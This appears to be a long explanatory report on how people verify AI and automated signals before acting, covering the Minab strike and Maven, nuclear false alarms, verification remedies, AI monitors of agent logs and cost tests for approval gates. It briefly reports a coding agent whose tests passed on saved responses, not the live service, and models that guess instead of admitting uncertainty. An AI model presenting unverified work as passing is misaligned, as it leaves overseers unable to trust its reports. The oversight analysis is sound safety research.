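The early and late accounts conflict less than they seem to, since people let the record go out of date and Maven then passed it on. The dispute is over whether a slower process without Maven would have caught the mistake. It might not have, since several earlier reviews had missed it. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and in those hours someone might have looked at a recent photograph. The later sources had direct knowledge of the inquiry, but they too were anonymous.

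Reports also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did inside Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. No published evidence shows that Claude helped select the school.

No source reports that software ordered the strike in Minab. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike met the rule that a human must approve the use of force.

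The pace of the strikes may have weakened that approval. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had chosen many of them well in advance. But former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

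#### Changes to targeting

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for reviewing targets before a strike.

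Using public information is the most promising of these changes because maps, business listings and recent photographs come from outside the military's database and can contradict it. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an error found today could return in a later plan unless someone fixes the record. The new flags could also encourage the habit that reportedly caused trouble in February, if staff assume that someone has checked any target without a flag.

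Outsiders cannot yet judge whether these changes address the real causes, because the inquiry's findings have not been published. A US official told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that Centcom received the findings in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further study. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*) and again in October. Some have since proposed legislation. By late October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

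### Time, a second source and a reason to doubt

People caught the false signal when they had time to look, another source to consult, and some reason to think the machine was wrong. These three conditions do not seem to have mattered equally, though there are too few cases to be sure.

Extra time alone did little to help people catch errors. The Minab record was wrong for about ten years, and waiting doesn't correct an outdated database entry. Petrov had only minutes, yet he correctly judged the missile warning to be false. More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because the evidence was about to change without anyone checking it.

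Better evidence existed in almost every case, but the cases differed in whether it reached the person deciding. NORAD's officers could call the radar stations directly, and whoever questioned the report on the Chinese ship could go back to the original intelligence. The captain of the *Vincennes* did not have the number he needed, although it was on a console in the same room. The 2019 note about the school was in the wrong computer system.

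People usually look for that evidence because they have doubts. In 1980 the missile counts kept changing, and in 1983 five missiles seemed too few for a nuclear war. The crew of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery had reason to believe the threat was real, because they were at war or under fire. The people who reviewed the Minab record saw nothing unusual in it.

Another explanation for the pattern is that people weighed the consequences of being wrong. Acting on a false nuclear warning could have killed millions, so officers had strong reason to hold back. The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews thought they would die if they waited. On this view, the officers in the nuclear cases may have been no better at judging signals than the crews who fired, and may only have required stronger evidence before acting. The cases can't separate these explanations, because the people with the most reason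 to hesitate often also had the best access to other evidence.

The seven false signals came from a test, a broken chip, sunlight, a misread display, a bad classification, a chatbot and an old file. None was forged, and several were crude enough to arouse suspicion. A forger who knew how Petrov reasoned would have shown him hundreds of missiles, and one who knew about the calls to the radar stations would have tried to interfere with those calls. These accidents therefore probably make the checks look more effective than they would be against an enemy.

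### Cases missing from the record

These cases are also not a representative sample. Investigators study errors that kill people, and journalists hear about those that alarm someone enough to talk. If a reviewer approves an action based on false information and nothing visibly goes wrong, nobody may find out. If the chatbot's report had led only to a few weeks of surveillance of the Chinese ship, the mistake might still be recorded as fact.

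Quiet successes are also missing from the record. US Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that, over 18 months, the missile warning system had produced about 150 false alarms serious enough to need evaluation. Only a handful became well known, and officers dealt with the rest as part of the job.

This can greatly distort the apparent catch rate. Suppose reviewers face 100 false signals and catch 50. If 80% of the catches become known but only 20% of the failures do, the public record will contain 40 catches and 10 failures, and reviewers will seem to stop 80% of errors. If the percentages are reversed, they will seem to stop 20%. We don't know which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between nuclear warning, where a false alarm sets off a chain of calls, and targeting, where evidence of an error may be buried under rubble.

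AI's part in a failure can also stay hidden for years. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid that killed the leader of Islamic State. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that preceded the current system, detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A count of AI-assisted targeting failures would have omitted this strike until Maven's role became public, and whether it was a failure is still disputed.

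People have also dismissed true warnings. On 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took their call assumed these were American bombers due that morning and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. The officer had a plausible innocent explanation and no quick way to test it, much as Petrov did 42 years later.

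## What makes human verification more reliable?

The officer who dismissed the radar report before Pearl Harbor could not quickly test it. Some remedies give reviewers a way to test a report, while others make them more likely to test it or keep them alert enough to see that they should. Better evidence matters most when someone may have forged the information.

### Two kinds of sensor

The United States watches for missile attacks with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and with radars that detect the missile itself minutes later. The military calls this dual phenomenology. Heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so something that misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other. In 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight for five missile launches, but that sunlight could not have produced missile tracks on a radar.

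The certainty commanders require depends on how much time they have. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from the command responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction calls for unambiguous warning of a possible attack on North America, but for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, it puts speed first and accepts more false reports. This is sensible because a false report that sends soldiers to shelter for a few minutes does far less harm than one that leads a president to start a nuclear war.

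The same instruction describes a safeguard against false agreement. A sensor's report travels to the warning centre over two links, a fast one and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Software deletes the second copy so that one detection doesn't look like two. An AI agent that gathers reports about a reservoir from several websites needs a similar safeguard.

A second sensor of the same kind protects less than one of a different kind. Two satellites can locate a missile more accurately than one and may expose a reflection visible from only one angle, but a large explosion would look hot to both. Different kinds of sensor can also share a weak point, such as a hacked network.

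Outsiders can't tell how many false alarms the second sensor stops, because officials blacked out the performance measures in the released instruction. The best public evidence is still the alarms of 1979 and 1980, which officers cancelled after checking with the radar and satellite stations.

### Calling back on a known line

A reviewer can check an alarming message by contacting the supposed sender by a route that the message did not supply. Many companies do this when an email gives new bank details for a supplier. An employee phones the supplier on the number already on file, so a forger would have to control that phone line as well as the email.

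Verification is more reliable when the reviewer chooses the channel used for it. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about US$25 million to fraudsters. The employee had been suspicious of the first message, but was reassured by a video call that seemed to be an independent check. The fraudsters had arranged the call, and the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues.

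A call-back can confirm who sent a message, but the sender may still be wrong. If the dam operator phones an engineer who reads the same database, the engineer will repeat the same false water level. Asking a neighbour what they can see from the window is more reliable than asking whether they have heard about the flood, because they may have heard the same false report.

Calls also fail in emergencies, when storms bring down lines and people are busy. The missile-warning instruction allows for this. If a command post does not answer a roll call, the operator says "Nothing Heard", continues and usually tries another line. Staff expect some silence during real events. The crew of the *Vincennes* instead treated an airliner's failure to answer as further evidence that it was hostile.

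### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature lets a reviewer check a file's origin without contacting anyone. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can test that code. If someone changes one pixel or digit, the test fails. Content credentials use this method to attach a signed record of how a picture or video was made and edited.

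A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed that exact file, but not that the file shows something real. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen that displays a fake flood. Some AI image generators also attach valid credentials, which state that AI made the picture, so a reviewer has to read the credentials rather than just check that they exist. The signing device can also have flaws. In 2025, Nikon revoked certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found that its multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on an image from another source.

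The dam's sensors could sign each reading along with the time and a serial number. This would expose an intruder who altered readings on the network or replayed old ones. But the signature would still be valid if the sensor broke, if someone lifted it out of the water or if the intruder stole the signing key. Satellite navigation has a similar limit. Europe's Galileo system now authenticates its messages, but a forger can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay. Receivers work out their position from arrival times, so the delay can produce a false position even though the messages are genuine.

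Missing camera credentials are weak evidence of forgery while most genuine material lacks them too. Suppose 5% of genuine flood videos carry valid credentials, compared with 0.1% of forgeries. Finding valid credentials would then multiply the odds that a video is genuine by 50. But if the video was equally likely to be genuine or forged beforehand, finding none would raise the chance of forgery only from 50% to 51%. If 95% of genuine videos carried credentials, finding none would raise it to 95%.

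An operator can therefore require signatures from the dam's own sensors, but should not reject a neighbour's video for lacking one. Messaging apps often strip signatures from files, so the video may have lost one that the phone added.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers are less likely to copy a machine's mistake if they record their own judgement first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom problems with advice labelled as AI-generated. Half of the advice was wrong. One group answered before reading the advice and could then change their answers, while another read the advice first.

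| Outcome | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The small loss when the advice was right could be due to chance, though the study could not rule out a larger loss. Taken at face value, these figures imply that judging first improves overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. Judging first may still be worthwhile with an agent that is wrong less often if approving a bad action does much more harm than refusing a good one.

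Making people pause before they see an AI's suggestion may work as well as making them record their own judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people which ingredient to remove from a meal to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. These three designs worked about equally well.

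When the AI was wrong, people using those three designs chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. People with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time, so the designs removed only part of the harm. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them most. A company that chose an approval screen by user satisfaction might therefore choose one that does little to prevent errors.

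The benefit can disappear when the AI is usually right. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people compared faces with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy was about the same whether they saw its answer immediately or only on request. They requested it for 27% of pairs, and then followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

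Deadlines also weaken this remedy. Haduong and Smith's participants judged every hotel review before seeing the AI's advice, but a 30-second limit made some of them use the advice less well. A dam operator with ten minutes has time for a half-minute pause, but it would have taken half the time available to the Patriot crew.

The missile-warning instruction uses a much shorter pause. In peacetime, operators at regional stations must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing a button twice. In a crisis, the site commander can reduce this to one action. Pressing twice can prevent an accidental release, but it gives the operator no new information and can soon become a habit.

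Making people answer questions about an agent's plan has not clearly helped. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who had to identify a plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps, but neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants linked answering questions about assumptions to lower accuracy than answering none.

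None of these designs helps if the operator relies on the same forged readings as the agent. The operator should therefore record what the camera or the neighbour shows before opening the agent's request.

### Showing the evidence that matters

An explanation helps reviewers if it makes a recommendation easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A live camera picture beside the reported reservoir level would make checking easier, but a paragraph about why the agent thinks the reservoir is rising would not. Timestamped raw readings from both sensors could also reveal a disagreement or an old value that a two-line summary hides.

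Nobody can inspect the source material for every step of a long task, so Sun and colleagues built a method to pick out the decisions most worth checking. Software sorts an agent's log into units, each containing the user's request, the agent's actions and its response. It groups the units by task and links each to the original record. An AI monitor then reads the organised log and lists decisions for the user to verify, with the evidence for each.

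The researchers tested the method on 100 real programming sessions, using users' later objections to identify the decisions that had needed checking. Eight AI models each tried to find the relevant evidence without seeing those objections. With the raw logs, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Every model did better with the organised logs, and the range rose to 37% to 61%. With raw logs, the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

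The gains are modest, and the experiment did not test whether people made better decisions with the monitor's help. A monitor that overlooks many important decisions could even do harm if users stop looking for the ones it misses.

The method found one fault that resembles a stale water level. A coding agent's tests of an outside service had passed, but they had used saved responses and never contacted the service. The monitor detected this and reported to the user that the live connection was still unverified. It would have more trouble with a forgery, because if an intruder inserted a fresh but false water level, the link would lead to a record that supported the agent's claim.

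### Planting test items

Airports make threats seem less rare to screeners by showing them fake ones. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at one airport caught 88% of planted threat images. They may catch fewer real threats, because some of the planted ones look wrong. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to spot these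 flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

Laboratory experiments support planting items under some conditions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets reliably reduced misses, apparently by making people expect more targets. But the planted items probably need to share features with the real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. Feedback during a burst reminds people that there are targets to find, whereas in the analysis by Caruso and colleagues it had the opposite effect when targets were rare.

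A company could test its reviewers by planting harmful requests among those its AI agent sends for approval, provided that approving one has no effect. Tests at the dam would need more care, because test data in a live system can be mistaken for a real emergency, as in the 1979 missile alarm, and operators who expect tests may dismiss a real flood as another one. The system would have to keep the spillway shut during a test but end the test as soon as a real alarm arrived.

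### Shorter shifts and drills with false data

Attention fades during long periods of monitoring. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and that half of it occurs in the first 15. This suggests rotating reviewers about every half-hour.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of declining vigilance but only four in real-world work. One found a decline after 30 minutes among radar operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators. Changing operators during an emergency also has a drawback, since the replacement has to learn what has already happened.

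Limiting the number of requests should reduce reviewers' fatigue, but an attacker could use up a fixed quota with harmless requests. Reviewers therefore need to see the most consequential requests first.

Drills can teach people what to do after they start to doubt an instrument. In the studies of seafarers and intelligence analysts described earlier, briefings and lessons led people to check more sources or judge images better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's early experiences with a system strongly affected how they used it later. This is a reason to let new operators see an agent fail in training, but early errors made no such difference in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment. Drills should also include scenarios where a suspicious-looking emergency turns out to be real, so that operators don't learn to reject everything odd.

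### A second reviewer

Two people can catch more errors than one if they work separately. Suppose each reviewer stops 60% of false requests and refuses 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. The last row of the table assumes that each relies on the other and becomes less careful, stopping only 35% of false requests and refusing 5% of sound ones.

| Arrangement | False requests stopped | Sound requests refused |
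|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either can refuse | 84% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, both must refuse | 36% | 1% |
| Two less careful reviewers, either can refuse | 58% | 10% |

Two reviewers who rely on each other could do slightly worse than one who takes full responsibility. If both stay careful and either can refuse a request, they will also refuse nearly twice as many sound requests as one reviewer would. This matters at a dam where a wrong refusal could cause a flood.

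A second checker seems to help less when the two people work together than when they work separately. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. In breast screening, where two radiologists often read each scan, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection over double screening.

AI can also serve as the second reader. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes AI that replaces one of two radiologists from AI that shows a radiologist its findings before the radiologist decides. AI that reads the scan separately cannot influence the radiologist's initial judgement.

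Requiring a second signature can stop one dishonest or careless person from acting alone, but it adds no evidence about the water level at the dam if both people read the same summary. The record of the Minab school passed several reviews because the reviewers relied on the same information. At the dam, one person could assess the agent's request while another checked the camera and phoned the neighbour without knowing what level the agent had reported.

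### Automated cross-checks and AI critics

Software can compare instruments continuously and test whether their readings are physically consistent. If a reservoir covers two square kilometres and rises 30 cm an hour, inflow must exceed outflow by about 167 cubic metres a second. If the river upstream carries only 20 cubic metres a second and there is little rain, at least one reading is wrong. To pass this check, someone who faked the reservoir level would also have to fake the river reading by the right amount.

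This calculation can't show which instrument is wrong, and a cloudburst below the river gauge could also make correct readings look impossible. When the readings don't match, someone should therefore go and look at the water, but the spillway should not stay shut because of the mismatch alone.

An AI critic, a second model that looks for weaknesses in the agent's request, can find problems that fixed rules miss. For example, it might notice that both water level readings came through the same radio link. But if it reads the same database as the agent, it will probably accept the same forged reading. The critic should consult sources that the agent did not use and give the operator something to check, such as a timestamped picture. If it reports only that the level is "verified", the operator has to trust the critic without being able to check its conclusion.

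AI critics may also defer too readily to other software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines this risk in models that use a scanning program to audit code. It tests remedies from research on people, including making the model commit to an answer before it sees the scanner's result. A critic at the dam could estimate the water level from the camera before it sees the agent's figure. If fog hides the painted scale, the critic should report that the scale is unreadable, because a guess based on the agent's figure would look to the operator like independent confirmation.

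## When should an AI agent have to wait for human approval?

Phoning a neighbour, adding a second reviewer or making people pause can make approval more reliable, but each takes time, and even careful reviewers sometimes refuse a sound action. Human approval is worth requiring only if the requirement prevents more harm than it causes.

### A cost test for approval gates

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action that has a probability p of being harmful, and that the harm would cost L. If the reviewer stops a share h of harmful actions, the gate saves p × h × L per proposal on average. Against that, the reviewer refuses a share f of sound actions, each refusal costs B, and every request costs D in delay and the reviewer's time. The gate is worth having when:

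p × h × L > (1 − p) × f × B + D

Suppose 1% of proposed actions are harmful and would cost $1,000 each. The reviewer also refuses 3% of sound actions, at $10 each, and every request costs $2 in delay. Requiring approval then costs about $2.30 per request, including about 30 cents for refusing sound actions. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, saves only $1.36 per request, which is less than the approval costs. At the automated checker's catch rate of 89%, the saving is $8.90.

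With these figures, a reviewer must catch at least 23% of harmful actions to justify the gate. If delay costs $10 per request, the gate costs about $10.30 and costs more than it saves at either catch rate, because even a reviewer who caught every harmful action would save only $10.

Delay is also likely to become a bigger problem as people use more agents. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) notes that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. An automated check is usually faster than human review, so its advantage may be larger than the example suggests.

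A reviewer who can't tell harmful actions from sound ones will refuse both at the same rate. Requiring that reviewer's approval can help only if the agent's proposals do more harm than good on average, and in that case switching the agent off would be better.

Few studies measure both missed harm and needless refusals. *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures both, using AI models as supervisors. Before each irreversible action in a simulated office, the supervisor can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another, but it can intervene only once per task. The supervisor is told that letting a mistake through and disrupting a run that would have succeeded both count against it.

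*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar cost model to decide what share of an agent's actions people should review. It assumes that an unreviewed error does more harm when later unreviewed actions build on it. In its example, the harm from an average unreviewed action starts at a third of the cost of a review, so reviewing every action would be wasteful. But because errors spread, reviewing about a fifth of actions still gives the lowest total cost. The model assigns no harm to reviewed actions, so it in effect assumes that reviewers catch every error.

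### When the information gets worse

Unreliable information makes an AI agent more likely to propose harmful actions, which increases the need for human approval. It also makes those actions harder for the reviewer to catch, because the reviewer and the agent often rely on the same source.

Suppose degraded information raises the share of harmful proposals from 1% to 10% and lowers the catch rate from 50% to 5%, and the other figures stay the same. The table assumes that forbidding a sound action costs $10, the same as refusing it.

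| Arrangement | Average loss per proposal, good information | Average loss per proposal, degraded information |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| Require approval | $7.30 | $97.30 |
| Forbid the action | $9.90 | $9.00 |

The gate prevents $5 of harm per proposal in both columns, so it passes the cost test in both. But with degraded information, $95 of harm per proposal gets past the reviewer, and forbidding the action would be far cheaper. The test compares a gate only with no gate, so anyone who uses it should also consider whether to forbid the action.

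Forbidding the agent to open the dam's spillway risks serious harm. Suppose that leaving the spillway shut in a real emergency does 1,000 units of harm and flooding the fields needlessly does 250, the same ratio as in the earlier example. Two sensors that a forger may control have both raised the alarm, so the chance of a real emergency is 47%.

| Arrangement | Average loss, before the cost of delay |
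|---|---|
| Keep the spillway shut | 471 |
| Open it without further checks | 132 |
| Open it unless the neighbour says the water looks normal | 107 |
| Open it unless an independent camera shows normal water | 6 |

An operator who has only the agent's summary can't make a better decision than opening the spillway immediately, so requiring approval would only add delay. Waiting for the neighbour is worthwhile if the delay adds less than about 25 units of loss, and waiting for the camera is worthwhile if it adds less than about 126. Most of the value of requiring approval comes from the independent source of information.

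Opening the spillway on every alarm would also encourage forgers. If they learned of the policy and sent more false alarms, the chance that an alarm was real would fall below 47%, and eventually it would be better to keep the spillway shut.

### What the cost test leaves out

Averages can hide a reviewer's failure to catch the worst cases. Suppose nine harmful proposals would each cost $100 and a tenth would cost $9,100, for an average of $1,000. A reviewer who stops only the nine small ones has a catch rate of 90% but prevents just $900 of the $10,000 in harm. Designers should therefore apply the test separately to each kind of harm, especially if the most damaging proposals are also the most convincing.

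Averages also suit losses that an organisation can absorb. A company can offset an occasional $1,000 mistake with small savings on thousands of other actions, but no amount of time saved would make up for a nuclear war. For disasters that have never happened, p is a guess, and the result of the test depends almost entirely on that guess.

The test also leaves out accountability. An approval gate establishes that an identifiable person made the decision as part of their job, which can make an organisation more careful even if that person catches few errors. But a reviewer who lacks evidence or authority may just take the blame for other people's mistakes.

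Legitimacy is also a reason to require human approval. Farmers whose fields may flood could accept a decision from an official they can question and vote out, but reject the same decision from software that makes fewer mistakes. They would not be irrational to accept some additional mistakes in return for that accountability, and they should have a say, along with the dam's owner, in how many are acceptable.

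### Criteria for placing a gate

Most published design rules for approval gates base the need for approval on how reversible and how serious an action is. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web agent whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, while scrolling a page never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

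*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking the most dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically, and sending everything else to a person.

These rules identify which actions need a check, but not whether the reviewer can carry one out. That depends partly on how much time the reviewer has and whether they have an independent channel for checking the information. An irreversible action with a ten-minute deadline and no independent evidence meets all the usual conditions for requiring human approval, but requiring it may do little good.

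| Can someone undo the action cheaply? | Can the reviewer check the facts in time? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Let the agent act, keep a record and inspect a sample |
| No | Yes | Require approval |
| No | No, but the system can wait safely | Hold, gather evidence, then require approval |
| No | No, and waiting is also dangerous | Decide beforehand what the agent may do |

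How strictly to require approval depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An email about a lunch booking can't be unsent, but it doesn't need human approval. Reversibility also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup only if someone notices the file is missing before the backup expires.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task. It recommends setting approval points according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, then relaxing them as an agent proves reliable.

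Proving reliability takes a lot of evidence. In the first example above, even a gate that catches 89% of harmful actions stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.26% of proposals are harmful. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a company would need to see about 1,160 proposals without a harmful one. That record would apply only to similar conditions. A year of good performance with accurate sensors doesn't show how an agent will behave when someone forges their readings.

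### Holding states, limits and stops

A system in a safe holding state can wait for an answer without the danger growing quickly. For example, a train can stop before a bridge, and a bank can leave a payment in a queue. The delay is useful only if someone uses it to gather independent evidence.

Where no holding state exists, engineers may be able to create one. Suppose the river below the dam can carry an extra 100 cubic metres of water a second without flooding the fields, and the agent may release that much without approval. The reservoir covers two square kilometres and is rising 30 cm an hour, so the release would slow the rise to 12 cm an hour. If the water is 5 cm below the crest, the operator would have 25 minutes to check the alarm instead of 10. If checks take 20 minutes on average, the chance of running out of time would fall from 61% to 29%. If the alarm is false, the dam would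 lose 360,000 cubic metres of stored water an hour, but the fields would not flood.

An attacker could still drain the reservoir with repeated false alarms, so the agent would also need a limit on how much it releases in total. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" of this kind for military AI agents. Each action has a score from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for transmitting an order to release a weapon. The agent adds up the scores and must pause for renewed human authorisation when the total reaches the limit. It must also show the operator its planned steps and how much of the budget they would use.

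A budget can stop an agent from doing serious harm through a series of small steps that would each pass a gate, but only if the agent can pause safely when the budget runs out. The scores can also be misleading. Reading a database changes nothing, but an out-of-date record can still lead to a disastrous strike, as the attack in Minab showed.

People can set limits in calm conditions, when they have time to examine the evidence and a forger cannot rush them. A cap on the dam's releases also holds whether the current reading is true or false. But a limit may be wrong for an unprecedented flood, so someone needs the authority to override it. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes a sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from anything they could damage, as safe but "high-maintenance" because developers must configure it for each new capability.

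Agents should usually be free to stop without asking. If an agent needs approval to halt a series of payments, the payments continue while the reviewer is away. The agent can safely suspend them at once and wait for approval to resume. Railway staff similarly stop trains on a weak report and inspect the track before restarting them.

Stopping is not always the cautious choice, though. Closing a half-open spillway during a flood stops the release of water but could destroy the dam. Designers should therefore require approval for whichever change increases the possible loss. They should also make restarting quick, because otherwise anyone who can trigger a stop with a forged report can keep the system shut down for long periods.

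### Who notices that the information is bad?

If an agent needs human approval only when information is doubtful, a person or some software has to recognise the doubt. If the agent does this itself, it has to report its own uncertainty.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a related tendency with factual questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A high rate means that a model tends to guess when it does not know the answer. The figures below come from two of the firm's 2026 publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November).

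| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |

A model can answer more questions correctly than others and still be worse at admitting when it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its overall score implies that it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of those it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers only 58% correctly but gets about 5% wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate also depends on its effort setting, falling from 11% at high effort to 4% at medium effort.

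If agents were just as ready to guess about doubtful sensor readings, a gate that relied on them to ask for help would miss many bad proposals. Its catch rate would be the share of bad proposals that the agent refers to a person, multiplied by the share of those that the person stops. If the reviewer stops 89% of the bad proposals they see, the gate would catch only 36% of all bad proposals with an agent that guesses 59% of the time, compared with 85% with an agent that guesses 4% of the time.

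These figures are only illustrative, because the benchmark tests recall of facts in fields such as law and medicine. A model that declines to answer when it can't recall a court ruling may still fail to detect that a water-level reading is forty minutes old. A convincing forged reading gives an agent no sign that it lacks information, so even a model that never guesses would have no reason to request help. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* rule has the same weakness, because an agent that accepts a false reading may rate its chance of success as high.

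A low rate alone doesn't make an agent useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining almost every question it finds difficult. An agent that did this at an approval gate could overwhelm the reviewer with requests.

Separate software can detect an old reading, a lost radio link or a disagreement between two sensors without relying on the agent's judgement. It can then require human approval for every action that depends on the suspect source. A good forgery might go undetected, so the reviewer should check an independent channel before approving the most serious actions, even when nothing seems wrong.

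### Four positions on approval

Some people believe a person should approve every grave action. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for rules that require a person to verify lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. He also wants independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to argue that humans should make the decisions in close ground combat. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

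Ramos accepts that AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at sea or at high altitude. But he thinks soldiers on a crowded street must judge people's intentions and context, which he believes AI cannot do.

His experience supports requiring human approval more for accountability than for accuracy. He immediately told his commander that the decision had been his responsibility, and software cannot take responsibility in that way. But his experienced colleagues and several sources of information all supported the same wrong conclusion, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented his mistake.

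Others put more weight on whether the reviewer can check the agent's action. Passi and Singh argue that overseers must know the system's abilities, see what it is doing, have control over it, and intervene before a small error becomes serious. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers rarely question whether effective oversight of a given system is possible. They suggest that an agent could let the reviewer choose between several options instead of accepting or rejecting one, and that nobody who benefits from approval should be the reviewer.

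Mitchell and colleagues also respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that people rarely study explanations closely, and that explanations may lead people to trust a system too much. The third is that agents will become aligned enough with human wishes to make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on tired reviewers' approvals could reward agents for making errors easy to overlook.

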